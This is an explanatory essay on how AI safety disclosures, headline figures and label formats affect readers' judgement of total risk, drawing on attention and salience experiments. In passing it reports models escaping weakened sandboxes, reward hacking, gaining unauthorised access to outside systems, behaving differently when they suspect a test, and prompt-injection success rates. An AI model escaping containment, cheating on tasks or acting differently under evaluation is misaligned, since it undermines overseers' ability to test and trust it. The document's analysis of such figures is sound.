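# How disclosure formats and headline metrics shape the reading of AI safety information

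## What AI safety disclosures report, and how one figure differs from total risk

AI developers publish information about the safety of their systems in forms ranging from reports of more than two hundred pages to a single percentage in a press release. Testing firms, rating bodies and journalists then repackage it. The disclosure format is the form in which a reader gets the information (prose, table, number, graph, grade or label), including the order and prominence of the items. Researchers have studied for decades how format affects readers of food labels, medicine leaflets and financial statements, but there is much less evidence for AI systems. The main worry is that readers may take a prominent figure about one part of a system's risk as a measure of its total risk.

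The US developer Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports these figures, and its headline is accurate. The article also reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had also rated catastrophic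 alignment risk as low, so the overall rating stayed the same even though the measured rate fell to about a seventh of the Mythos 5.1 figure.

A model can have a lower rate of undesirable behavior than its predecessor and still pose more risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, dated 30 June 2026, reports an "overall lower rate of undesirable behaviors" than Sonnet 4.6 and describes the new model as generally safer for agentic work, in which a model plans and acts through tools by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* for the same model, dated the same day, rates alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it) as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

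### The forms of disclosure and their readers

Google researchers introduced model cards in a 2018 paper. A model card is a short, structured document that describes a trained model, its intended use and its measured performance. Google's *Model Cards* gives the example of a dog-breed classifier, whose card might report which photos give the most accurate results and whether the classifier works when dogs are very close, very far away or half out of view. Google writes these cards for developers and other technical readers, but expects companies, regulators and end users to find them useful too.

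*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), uses "system card" for a document on how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a specific task. Large developers now use the term more broadly, for a report on a released AI system that covers its tests, its safeguards and the release decision. These reports can be very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, has more than 240 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, each with several groups of evaluations. Google splits the material between a model card and a safety and security report, which for Gemini 4 have 14 and 217 pages, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by the newsletter writer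 thezvi.

Anthropic also issues risk reports, which cover all of its models at the time of publication, along with its safeguards, and give an overall level of risk. Anthropic contrasts these with system cards, each of which covers one new model and how it changes the assessment. Every major release comes with a system card but not always a risk report, so at many launches the newest document describes the change in risk, and the fuller account of total risk is in an older one.

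A safety label is a much shorter, standard display, such as a seal, scale or table, meant to show users how safe a system is. NTIA discussed labels that would present the most important facts about a model in a brief, comparable form, modelled on the Nutrition Facts panel on American food. It also reproduced one such label created by the software company Twilio.

Outside organizations use their own formats. The security company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models and keeps the results of its 17 benchmarks separate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations into one score for users and decision-makers. A company grade is a letter or score for a developer and its safety practices, while most of the other formats concern a model.

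The headline figure has no single issuer. It is the one number or grade from a longer report that people repeat most often, and it can change its meaning on the way. One of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* carried the result under a headline that promised readers "the Most Honest Ones", which is a good deal wider than not cheating on 25 tasks. (The article itself does point out that results differ with the type of test.)

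These formats reach people with different needs. Users want to know whether a chatbot is safe to use. Companies that want to host a model on their own machines want to know how it behaves by default, as Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter explained in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Officials may receive confidential material. Investors have recently become readers too; by the dates in Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company launched the roadshow for its share offering the day after it released Mythos 5.2. Journalists read the disclosures for the general public, and a few specialists read the long documents line by line. One of these specialists, thezvi, told his subscribers that most of them didn't need to do the same.

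All of these readers struggle to compare developers. NTIA found in 2024 that model cards and system cards varied widely in breadth and depth, so an outsider could not tell whether a gap reflected the system or an executive's decision. Researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards and audit results were important but did not serve users or affected communities.

### Sub-metrics and aggregate risk

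A sub-metric is a measure of one part of a system's risk, such as the success rate of one kind of attack. Aggregate risk is the expected harm from all hazards together, given how likely, how severe and how frequent each is. In symbols:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × rate × severity), with one term for each hazard

Exposure is the number of occasions in a given period when the hazard could occur, such as the attacks people attempt in a year or the tasks they give an agent. The rate is the share of those occasions when it does occur. Severity is the average harm when it occurs, in a unit common to all the hazards, such as dollars or lives. Expected values can be added even if the hazards are not independent, as long as the same harm is not counted under two of them.

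Most published sub-metrics estimate a single rate under test conditions. With ten hazards, the formula has thirty inputs, and the success rate of one kind of attack is only one of them. An item's salience is how strongly it attracts attention, regardless of how much it matters. Moving a percentage from page 234 to the headline makes it more salient but doesn't change how much it contributes to the sum.

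The formula also explains how Anthropic could call Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on essentially every dimension it could measure, yet say that the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. Such a guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire him for harder climbs and follow him to more dangerous places, which can more than cancel the extra care. In the formula, the guide's care lowers the rate, while his skill raises exposure and severity. Anthropic's concerns about the model fit the formula in much the same way. A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong (severity), and people give it more autonomy and watch it less (exposure, and probably a higher chance that a mistake runs its course).

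Total risk is therefore a property of a system in use, including its customers and safeguards, more than of a trained model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Any figure for the model without safeguards is the same for both, but the expected harm almost certainly differs.

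### Three worked examples

Suppose attackers make 1 million attempts against a model in a year and 4% succeed. (These numbers are invented.) Only 2% succeed against the next model, and the developer announces that it has halved the attack success rate. But the new model is cheaper and does more, so more people use it, and attackers now make 4 million attempts a year. Successful attacks rise from 40,000 to 80,000. If severity is unchanged, the harm per year has doubled even though the risk per attempt has halved. Someone deciding whether to let an agent open one suspicious email should look at the rate, while a regulator or an insurer should look at the total.

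Rates also depend on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported three cases of unauthorised access to real outside systems from a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, and four from a scan of 481 million. The rates are about 1 in 47,000 and 1 in 120 million, although the two scans found nearly the same set of events.

A success rate per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can do when one success is enough, for example to steal a password. If an attack works 1% of the time (again an invented figure) and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%.

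Real attacks can depart far from the assumption that attempts are independent. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview against prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in content that the model processes for a user. With the model operating a computer in extended-thinking mode and no extra safeguards, 0.43% of single attempts succeeded, and within 200 attempts the attacker reached 21.43% of its goals. If the attempts had been independent, that second figure would have been about 58%. A plausible reason for the gap is that a few goals are easy to reach while most resist repeated attempts. (21.43% is 3 in 14, and the other 200-attempt figures in the table are also multiples of a fourteenth, so the number of goals was probably small.) With safeguards on, the single-attempt figure fell to 0.32%, which would look like progress to a reader who saw only that figure, but the 200-attempt figure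 stayed at 21.43%.

People who repeat an attack success rate can easily leave out the number of attempts it covers. iAfrica reported that attackers had compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg gave the same 2.3% as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks. If 2.3% were the rate per attack, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attacks would be nearly 30%, more than ten times the figure iAfrica reported.

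The remaining example has two hazards, one improving and one getting worse. All the numbers are invented.

| Hazard | Occasions per year | Rate, old → new | Harm per event | Expected harm, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1,000,000 | 2% → 1% | $50 | $1.0m → $0.5m |
| Agent deletes a client's data | 100,000 | 0.1% → 0.2% | $10,000 | $1.0m → $2.0m |
| Total | | | | $2.0m → $2.5m |

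The developer can truthfully announce that prompt injection has halved, even though expected harm has risen by a quarter because another rate increased from a small value to one that is still small.

Safety disclosures often report mixed results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card and improved in long conversations about biological weapons. It got worse in conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These results alone don't show whether total risk went up or down.

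### Ways of combining the parts

Adding up expected harm is the most complete method, but it needs the most information. It also hides differences between kinds of risk. A million losses of $1 each and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster both come to $1 million in expected harm, though hardly any regulator would treat them alike.

Developers' own frameworks for severe risks rely on thresholds. They assess each hazard at its worst and check whether it crosses a threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage in which OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity and at High for biological and chemical capabilities. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. This kind of rule suits catastrophic risk, where a good score on bias should not offset help with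 a pathogen. But it leaves out everything below the threshold, including steady growth towards it and several hazards that are all just under it. It can also be unclear where the threshold is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2's biology results did not cross the higher threshold, then asked what number would have.

A weighted index averages the sub-metrics into one score. The score is easy to rank and repeat, but strength in one component can offset weakness in another, and the weights are value judgements that most readers will never look up. An index's scope matters even more than its weights. The index from Artificial Analysis measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm introduced it by citing recent incidents in which models pursued goals with harmful side effects, and called the index a first step. Refusal tests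 cover little of that kind of harm, but the index still appears on the leaderboard as "Safety Index".

For the two invented hazards in the table, a publisher could honestly report a worse result, no change or an improvement, depending on which of these methods it used. The sum worsened from $2.0 million to $2.5 million. The worst single hazard rose from $1 million to $2 million but stayed below a $3 million threshold, so a report based on that threshold would show no change. An index that averages the share of occasions without a failure improved from 98.95 to 99.4.

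### Why no agreed total exists for AI

Total risk is hard to estimate from a test result partly because data are missing. A laboratory test fixes the number of attempts, but nobody knows in advance how many real attackers will try, how hard they will try, or what skills they will have. Anthropic wrote that how far measured help with biological weapons translates into real-world risk depends on hands-on laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and access to materials, all of which are difficult to quantify.

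Test rates may not match rates in ordinary use either. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 came from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks required escape, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the model escapes during office work. A model may also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

There is no accepted common scale for comparing the severity of a biased answer, a leaked password and an epidemic. Even within one company, definitions of the worst category can differ. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its voluntary scaling policy for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and in its compliance framework for harms that include more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage.

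Developers therefore use judgement to rate the total in words, such as "low" or "very low but not negligible". Since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put more weight on such overall assessments and less on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company conceded that its overall rating for Mythos Preview "involves judgment calls", because the model had reached the ceiling of many of the objective tests, leaving the company to rely on noisy trends and staff opinions. thezvi described the later ratings as "a function of vibes", though he thought most of the decisions were good. Judgement can account for things that no sub-metric measures. For example, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low with Mythos 5.1 because it was more uncertain after the cybersecurity incidents. However, outsiders cannot recompute such a rating or compare it with another company's.

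### Noticing, understanding and judging the whole

A gap between a headline and a system card does not by itself show that readers are misled. That depends on three separate questions: whether readers notice the figure, whether they understand it, and whether they judge the total risk correctly.

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit scored 6 or higher, on a ten-point scale, for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The figure is easy to notice but harder to understand. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explained that a score of 6 means that readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The 43% therefore does not include transcripts in which the model merely suspected a test. cheema objected that Anthropic had not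 published whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader who knows exactly what the 43% measures still cannot tell how far to discount the rest of the safety assessment.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Eye-tracking and memory tests can show whether people noticed a number, and a quiz can show whether they understood it. Testing whether they judged the total risk correctly is harder, because experimenters need a correct total to compare the answers with, and none exists for real AI systems. Researchers can instead invent products and set their total risk, or change only the format of a disclosure and check whether people's judgement of the risk changes.

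## Whether information about one attribute draws attention from the others

In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, the economist John Conlon (2025) used coins and coloured boxes to create a product with a known total value. This let him measure attention displacement, in which information about one attribute reduces the weight a reader gives to the others. His participants chose between small sums of money, so any implication for AI safety information is an inference.

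In displacement, information about one attribute changes the weight a reader gives the others, although she has learned nothing about them or their importance. Other problems can look similar. A reader may ignore a model's biology results because she never saw them. Partial disclosure, in which readers see some quality measures of a product and not others, produces this kind of ignorance, and showing her the results solves it. If a system card contains so many results that each gets little weight, whichever one the developer puts first, the problem is overload. A shopper who takes a good efficiency grade on an energy label as proof of low total consumption has a false belief, while displacement can happen to people whose beliefs are all correct. Sometimes a reader is also right to change the weights. Once she learns that a model has no internet access, for example, she should care less about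 its skill at attacking remote computers.

Read, McDonald and Cubitt, in *Comparison-specific preferences*, studied an effect close to overload that they call attentional dilution. They imagine a buyer who would pay $100 more for alloy wheels when two cars differ in nothing else. If the cars also differ in make and many other ways, they predict that the buyer will pay less than $100 extra for the wheels, because each difference gets less attention. In their experiments, participants chose how much money would make up for getting a box of chocolates or a fountain pen late, or for having only a chance of getting it. Both delay and risk generally counted for less when the two options were different goods than when they were the same good. The first experiment, on delay, had 306 participants and used hypothetical choices. By the same logic, a company comparing AI models that differ in price,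 speed and coding ability may give safety less weight than it would if the models differed only in safety, though the experiments did not test choices between software products.

### A model of attention

Conlon models a person who is deciding whether to buy a good with several attributes:

perceived value = Σ v × [θ × believed level + (1 − θ) × default], with one term for each attribute

Here v is how much the person values one unit of the attribute, and the believed level is how much of it she thinks the good has. Her attention to it, θ, runs from 0 to 1. The default is the level she uses to the extent that she isn't paying attention. If she believes an attribute is worth 20 cents and her attention to it is 0.5, it adds 10 cents to her perceived value when the default is zero and 15 cents when the default is worth 10 cents.

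In this model, attention means the weight an attribute gets in the decision, whether or not the person looks at it or consciously thinks about it. Conlon gives the example of a pedestrian who adjusts her step to uneven pavement without realizing it. Someone may also look straight at a number and not use it, so eye-tracking alone cannot measure θ.

Attention (θ) is hard to measure in ordinary life. If an investor's opinion of an AI model stays the same when its bias score gets worse, he may not care about bias, he may not know that the score changed, or he may know and care but leave it out of his judgement. In the theoretical model, his response is the product of preference, belief and attention, so the three can't be separated using his choices alone. An experimenter who already knows his preferences and beliefs can work out his attention.

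### Coins and coloured boxes

In December 2022 Conlon recruited 590 US residents on the survey platform Prolific for a preregistered experiment. Each made 80 choices between two options, and one choice, picked at random, determined a cash bonus. Option A was a sum of money, about 40 cents on average, plus a ticket for a small lottery. Option B was some pennies, nickels and dimes and three coloured boxes. Each box was worth 0, 10 or 20 cents, based on how the participant had ranked the colours at the start, so the values were easy to remember. The value of each kind of coin also varied in steps of 10 cents.

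After 20 choices, most participants began to see a line at the top of the screen about one attribute of Option B, such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!" They had been told that this attribute was chosen at random and was no more likely to matter than the others, and they had to answer a question about this correctly before they could start. Most of them did not need the reminder, since 74% gave the right value for every coin and colour at the end.

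People weighted the attributes unevenly even before any messages appeared. If they had always taken the more valuable option, an extra 10 cents on any attribute of an option would have raised the chance of choosing that option by about 13 percentage points. The actual increase was 12.8 points for Option A's sum of money, which was shown separately in larger type; 9.6 for the coins; 4.5 for the boxes; and 1.4 for the lottery, which did not appear on the choice screen.

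A message raised the response to the attribute it described by 69%, from 7.4 points per 10 cents to 12.5. This brought it close to full attention. The response to the other attributes fell by about 10%, a small loss for any one of them, but together the losses came to 3.8 points, or 75% of the 5.1-point gain. The net change in attention across all attributes was too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 437 participants who knew every value, the gain was 77% and the loss was again 10%, so the messages are unlikely to have worked by teaching people something new.

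The average combines different effects for attributes that participants already noticed and those they neglected. Messages about coins, which participants already noticed, raised the response to the coin by 2.2 points and lowered the response to everything else by a total of 5.6. Messages about the neglected boxes raised the response to the boxes by 8.5 points and lowered the response to everything else by 2.5, though this decrease was not statistically significant. Each estimate uses only about half of the sample, so the exact ratios are uncertain. If AI disclosures work in the same way, repeating a well-known figure takes more attention from the other results than publicising an obscure one.

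A message about another attribute could also undo the extra attention. One group stopped seeing messages after another 20 choices and kept giving the described attribute its higher weight. A second group began seeing a message about a different attribute in place of the old one, and the extra weight disappeared almost completely. In an earlier version of the paper, *Attention, Information, and Persuasion* (2024), Conlon concluded that a policy-maker or advertiser who directs people's focus to one feature also distracts them from others.

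This pattern also helps rule out the explanation that the messages worked by removing doubt about what a red box was worth, because that effect should have persisted after a new message arrived. When the researcher asked participants how they had chosen, only 7 of the 590 mentioned the messages and none mentioned what he might want, which suggests they weren't trying to please him.

### Neglect, and bad news that raised demand

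The messages also made people choose Option B more often, by 2.2 percentage points, even though the random draw made the news neither good nor bad on average. If inattentive participants had assumed the usual number of dimes, a reminder would have raised their opinion of Option B when there were more dimes than usual and lowered it when there were fewer, and the two effects would have cancelled out over many choices. Since demand rose, inattentive participants must have been counting the dimes at less than their average value, perhaps at nothing. Conlon calls this neglect, and in the model it corresponds to a default of zero.

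The lottery gave a more striking result. Anyone who chose Option A also rolled five virtual dice and won $1 or $2 if the dice totaled 12 or less. The chance of this is about 10%, but participants guessed 27% on average. During the last 20 choices, a third of participants saw a reminder of the lottery that included the true odds. Although these odds were lower than most of them had guessed, the reminder raised the share choosing Option A by 5.1 points. Another third saw the same reminder without the odds, and their share rose by 9.1 points. Correcting the odds therefore lowered the share by about 4 points, but the attention the reminder drew to the lottery raised it by more.

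Drawing attention to a hazard, unlike drawing attention to a benefit, makes the whole look worse. A developer who announces that only 0.3% of prompt injection attempts succeed may alarm customers who had never considered prompt injection, even if they would have guessed a higher rate when asked. A figure meant to reassure may therefore not do so, though this is an extrapolation from a dice game.

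Drawing attention away from other attributes doesn't always worsen decisions. In a second experiment, with 211 people, Conlon set the values so that one attribute always determined which option paid more. A message about that attribute cut the share of wrong choices by 8.3 percentage points, and a message about an attribute that didn't affect the answer cut it by 4.6. Without messages, participants chose Option B 41% of the time, although it was the better option 70% of the time, so anything that drew attention to Option B pushed them in the right direction.

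### Six equal risks

Conlon tested the model only with money, but it can also apply to risk. Suppose an AI system has six hazards, each with an expected harm of 10 units, for a true total of 60. A reader knows all six figures but attends to each at 0.5, with a default of zero. She counts 5 units for each hazard and perceives a total of 30.

The developer now puts the figure for one hazard in its headline. The figure is accurate, and she already knew it. If her attention shifts as attention did in the experiment, θ for that hazard rises by 69%, from 0.5 to 0.845, which adds 3.45 units to her total. Together, the other five hazards lose 75% of that amount, about 2.59 units, so θ for each drops to about 0.45. Her perceived total is now 8.45 + (5 × 4.48), or about 31.

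The perceived total has barely moved and is still about half the true total, but the headline hazard now makes up 27% of it, up from 17%. This matters when hazards change in different directions. Suppose that in the next model the headline hazard falls from 10 units to 5, while one of the others rises from 10 to 16. The true total rises from 60 to 61. A reader who attended to all six hazards equally would perceive a rise from 30 to 30.5. A reader who sees the headline both times perceives a fall from 30.9 to 29.3, even though she has read both results and believes them.

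Neglect may be the wrong assumption for hazards. Some people fear the worst about anything they haven't looked into, and for them the default would be higher than the true level. The total they perceive then changes in the opposite direction when the headline appears:

| Default for each hazard | Perceived total before the headline | Perceived total after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units (neglect) | 30 | 30.9 |
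| 10 units (the true level) | 60 | 60 |
| 15 units (fear) | 75 | 74.6 |

Attention replaces part of the fearful reader's exaggerated guess with the true figure, so the headline calms her slightly. But she makes the same mistake as the neglectful reader about the change between the two models. Her perceived total falls by about 1.5 units while the real total rises by 1, because her response to a change depends on θ and not on the default.

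A prominent danger might also raise the default. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes two rival hypotheses: when one risk becomes acute, worry about it either crowds out worry about other risks or spreads to them. Earlier evidence is mixed. In the neglect example, each unit the reader adds to her default for the other five hazards raises her perceived total by about 2.8 units, three times as much as the shift in attention did. Even a small spread of worry would therefore affect the total more than displacement would.

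### Brighter fees and interest rates

Conlon drew attention with a message, but emphasis on the page can also affect choices. Hilchey, Osborne and Soman, in *Does the visual salience of credit card features affect choice?*, showed 1,615 adults in the United States and Canada two credit cards side by side, in tables of the features that Canadian rules require banks to list. Participants had to pick the cheaper card for someone carrying a $3,000 balance for ten months. The two cards cost the same, because one had a lower annual fee and the other a lower interest rate. The text was grey on black, but some participants saw the fee, the interest rate or both in bright white.

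Showing the fee in bright text multiplied the odds of choosing the low-fee card by 2.84, while showing the interest rate in bright text multiplied them by 0.35. An even chance of choosing that card would rise to about 74% with a bright fee and fall to about 26% with a bright interest rate. These figures exclude the 464 people who failed at least one of five checks in which one card was better on both fee and interest rate. The effects were weaker but still clear when everyone was included. Bright text also influenced people who answered all three questions of a financial literacy quiz correctly.

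This experiment gives less clear evidence of displacement, because a choice between two cards cannot show whether the bright feature gained weight, the dim one lost it, or both. Response times hint at displacement, since participants took about 41 seconds when nothing was bright and 28 when only the interest rate was. Hilchey and colleagues take the difference as a sign that participants skimmed the rest. Some participants may also have assumed that the designer had highlighted whatever mattered most. Conlon ruled this out by explaining the random draw, but readers of a system card make the same assumption about its first page, often with good reason.

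The cards in the experiment cost the same, so participants lost nothing by following the bright text. Hilchey and colleagues warn regulators that some real customers would lose out. A person who pays off her balance every month owes no interest, so an emphasised interest rate could steer her to a card with a higher fee and no benefit to her. The contrast between white and grey text was also much stronger than anything regulators ask for. US rules require slightly larger and bolder type for the long-term interest rate, which had little or no effect on choice in earlier laboratory tests.

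### Theories of what stands out

Economists disagree about why some attributes get more weight than others. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's 2013 focusing theory, people give too much weight to the attributes on which the options differ most. In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Salience and Consumer Choice*, people judging a good give disproportionate weight to its salient attribute, the one that lies furthest from its average level in the set of options.

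The two theories often make the same prediction, but they can differ for an option that is near average on the attribute that varies most. Suppose attacks succeed against three hypothetical AI systems 1%, 20% and 40% of the time, and the systems wrongly refuse 3%, 9% and 3% of harmless requests. Suppose also that a reader cares equally about a percentage point of either rate. The focusing theory predicts that she will give too much weight to the attack rates of all three systems, because those rates vary much more than the refusal rates. The salience theory predicts the same for the first and third systems, but predicts that she will give too much weight to the second system's refusal rate, because it is well above the average of 5% while its attack rate is almost exactly average.

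Neither version considers where a number appears or how large the type is. *Salience* (2022), a later review by the same three economists, takes a wider view, in which stimuli attract attention through contrast with their surroundings, surprise or prominence. Conlon's results fit this wider view best. A redundant line of text had a large effect, while the size of the amounts had a modest one. That modest effect was the opposite of what the focusing theory predicts, since participants responded slightly less to each extra cent when an attribute's value was already high. They also gave 26% less weight to an attribute of Option B that never changed than to those that did. This is consistent with a role for surprise, though the estimate was only marginally significant.

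The theories have different practical implications for AI disclosures. If attention depends on differences between systems, readers will overweight whichever test separates the models most, and rearranging a system card will achieve little. If prominence matters more, whoever writes the summary or press release has considerable influence over how much weight readers give each result.

These theories were first developed to explain choices, and people may judge danger differently. *How People Use Statistics* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to judgements of probability. In its model, people attend to the salient features of a statistical problem and neglect others, even relevant ones, so they answer a somewhat different question from the one asked. This makes it more plausible that the theories apply to risk as well as money, but it doesn't provide the percentages used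 in the six-risk example.

### Evidence from worries about real risks

The idea that people have a limited capacity for worry predates these experiments, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier poster by the same team, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found the same pattern for terrorism. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had declined.

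Critics of the debate about AI and human extinction argue that it distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks.

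The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first study, the headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of the severity of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no such drop.

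Hoes and Gilardi's study is the most direct evidence on AI risks, and it counts against the simple claim that people who hear about one danger stop worrying about the others. It is weaker evidence about displacement in Conlon's sense. His participants' beliefs about each attribute stayed the same while its weight in an overall choice changed. A survey question about bias makes the respondent think about bias, which probably pushes θ for that hazard close to 1 when they answer. Displacement should appear when participants have to weigh all the risks in one decision without prompting, but Hoes and Gilardi did not ask for such a decision. The pandemic studies fit this reading, since attention fell while worry, when researchers asked about it, did not. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study also described whole categories of danger, and none resembled a test result from a system card.

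### From a choice screen to a system card

There are good reasons to doubt that the 69% and 10% figures would carry over to AI disclosures. The coin task was abstract, a mistake cost a few cents, and the median participant finished the session in 21 minutes, which leaves at most 16 seconds for each of the 80 choices. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release can take weeks, reread earlier pages and use a checklist that forces her to consider every hazard. Such a checklist would probably remove much of the effect.

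The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and none of these experiments tested professional evaluators. Specialists know which results matter and may be harder to distract. The credit-card experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because people with good financial knowledge also followed the bright text, but three quiz questions are a weak test of expertise.

Above all, participants did not have to read a long document. All of Option B's attributes fitted on one screen, and most participants knew what each was worth. Many readers of a system card will never reach most of its results. A headline cannot draw their attention away from results they have never seen, so their larger problem is not knowing those results. Displacement is a greater danger for people who know several of the results and have to form one opinion of the whole system.

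## How a good score on one measure is taken for a good result overall

A reader who knows only one or two results has to guess the rest. The halo effect, substitution or the mere-presence effect can then lead the reader from a good score on one measure to a good opinion of the whole. Researchers have studied these errors mainly with household products, food and cigarettes, so conclusions about AI disclosures are inferences from that research.

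In the halo effect, a good impression of one attribute of a person or product raises someone's opinion of the others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after he noticed that army officers who thought well of a subordinate in one respect tended to rate him highly in others. A reader who learns that a model resists prompt injection, and concludes that it is probably careful with private data too, may be making the same mistake. If developers who work hard on security also tend to work hard on privacy, one good result is some evidence of another, but the reader is wrong to assume a closer connection than there is.

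Substitution means answering an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. Waechter, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2015), in *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels*, describe an earlier experiment by two of them on the environmental impact of driving. Participants were asked about the driving but judged the cars, which was easier. They rated the driver of a Prius, a hybrid car, as more energy-friendly than the driver of a sport utility vehicle, although the SUV driver covered a much shorter distance and used less fuel.

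In the mere-presence effect, people infer that a product is good or bad from the fact that it comes with a number, and largely ignore how high the number is. Yu (2025) tested this effect in seven preregistered studies, reported in *Consumer Inferences and Heuristics Under Incomplete Information*.

Each error needs a different test. To find a halo effect, an experimenter asks people about attributes the label doesn't cover. Substitution shows up when the easy measure favours one product and the measure that matters favours another. To test for the mere-presence effect, the experimenter changes the number and checks whether people's opinions change with it.

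### What the letter on an energy label measures

The European Union's energy label is useful for studying substitution because it shows both an easy measure and the one that matters for total consumption. The easy measure is the efficiency class, a coloured letter that went up to A+++ at the time of the main experiments, while annual consumption in kilowatt-hours (kWh) appears as a plainer figure.

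The letter depends on the size of the appliance. For televisions, it reflected roughly how much power the set used per square decimetre (dm²) of visible screen. A small television and a large one could therefore have the same class and very different electricity bills. The larger one could even have the better class, as in this pair with invented power figures:

| | 40-inch television | 60-inch television |
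|---|---|---|
| Screen area | 44 dm² | 99 dm² |
| Power per dm² | 1.3 watts | 1.0 watts |
| Total power | 57 watts | 99 watts |
| Consumption at 4 hours a day | 84 kWh a year | 145 kWh a year |

The 60-inch set is more efficient but uses 73% more electricity, because its efficiency class describes a rate rather than the total kilowatt-hours it uses. The class is useful to a shopper who has already decided on a 60-inch screen and wants the one that uses the least electricity, but it misleads her if she is also choosing the size. Waechter and colleagues call judging consumption by efficiency class the "energy-efficiency fallacy."

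### What the label did to people's gaze

To see whether the label encourages this mistake, Waechter and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where 117 adults in German-speaking Switzerland looked on a screen as they chose one of four televisions and one of four freezers. About half chose for themselves, and the rest chose for someone who wanted to use as little energy as possible. Everyone saw a table of features that included both energy measures, and about half of each group also saw the energy labels. The labels largely repeated the energy information in the table, much as Conlon's messages repeated coin values that most of his participants already knew.

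The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The table gives the average share of fixations that fell on each energy measure.

| Choice | Efficiency class, without → with label | Annual kWh, without → with label |
|---|---|---|
| Television for oneself | 6% → 11% | 6% → 8% |
| Television to save energy | 8% → 17% | 14% → 16% |
| Freezer for oneself | 7% → 11% | 6% → 8% |
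| Freezer to save energy | 9% → 14% | 14% → 14% |

People who wanted to save energy looked more at the annual consumption, the figure they needed, when there was no label, but looked about equally often at both when there was one. For televisions, this shift was very unlikely to be chance. The result for freezers was less certain. It missed the usual 0.05 threshold on the main measure, the share of fixations (p = 0.066), but passed it on the number of fixations (p = 0.021).

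Waechter and colleagues conclude that the energy label leads people to pay less attention to actual consumption. Their figures support a weaker claim, that the label makes the efficiency class more prominent relative to annual consumption, which is the more useful figure. The share of fixations on annual consumption didn't fall in any of the four comparisons. The extra looks at the class came at the expense of other information, such as prices, pictures and technical features.

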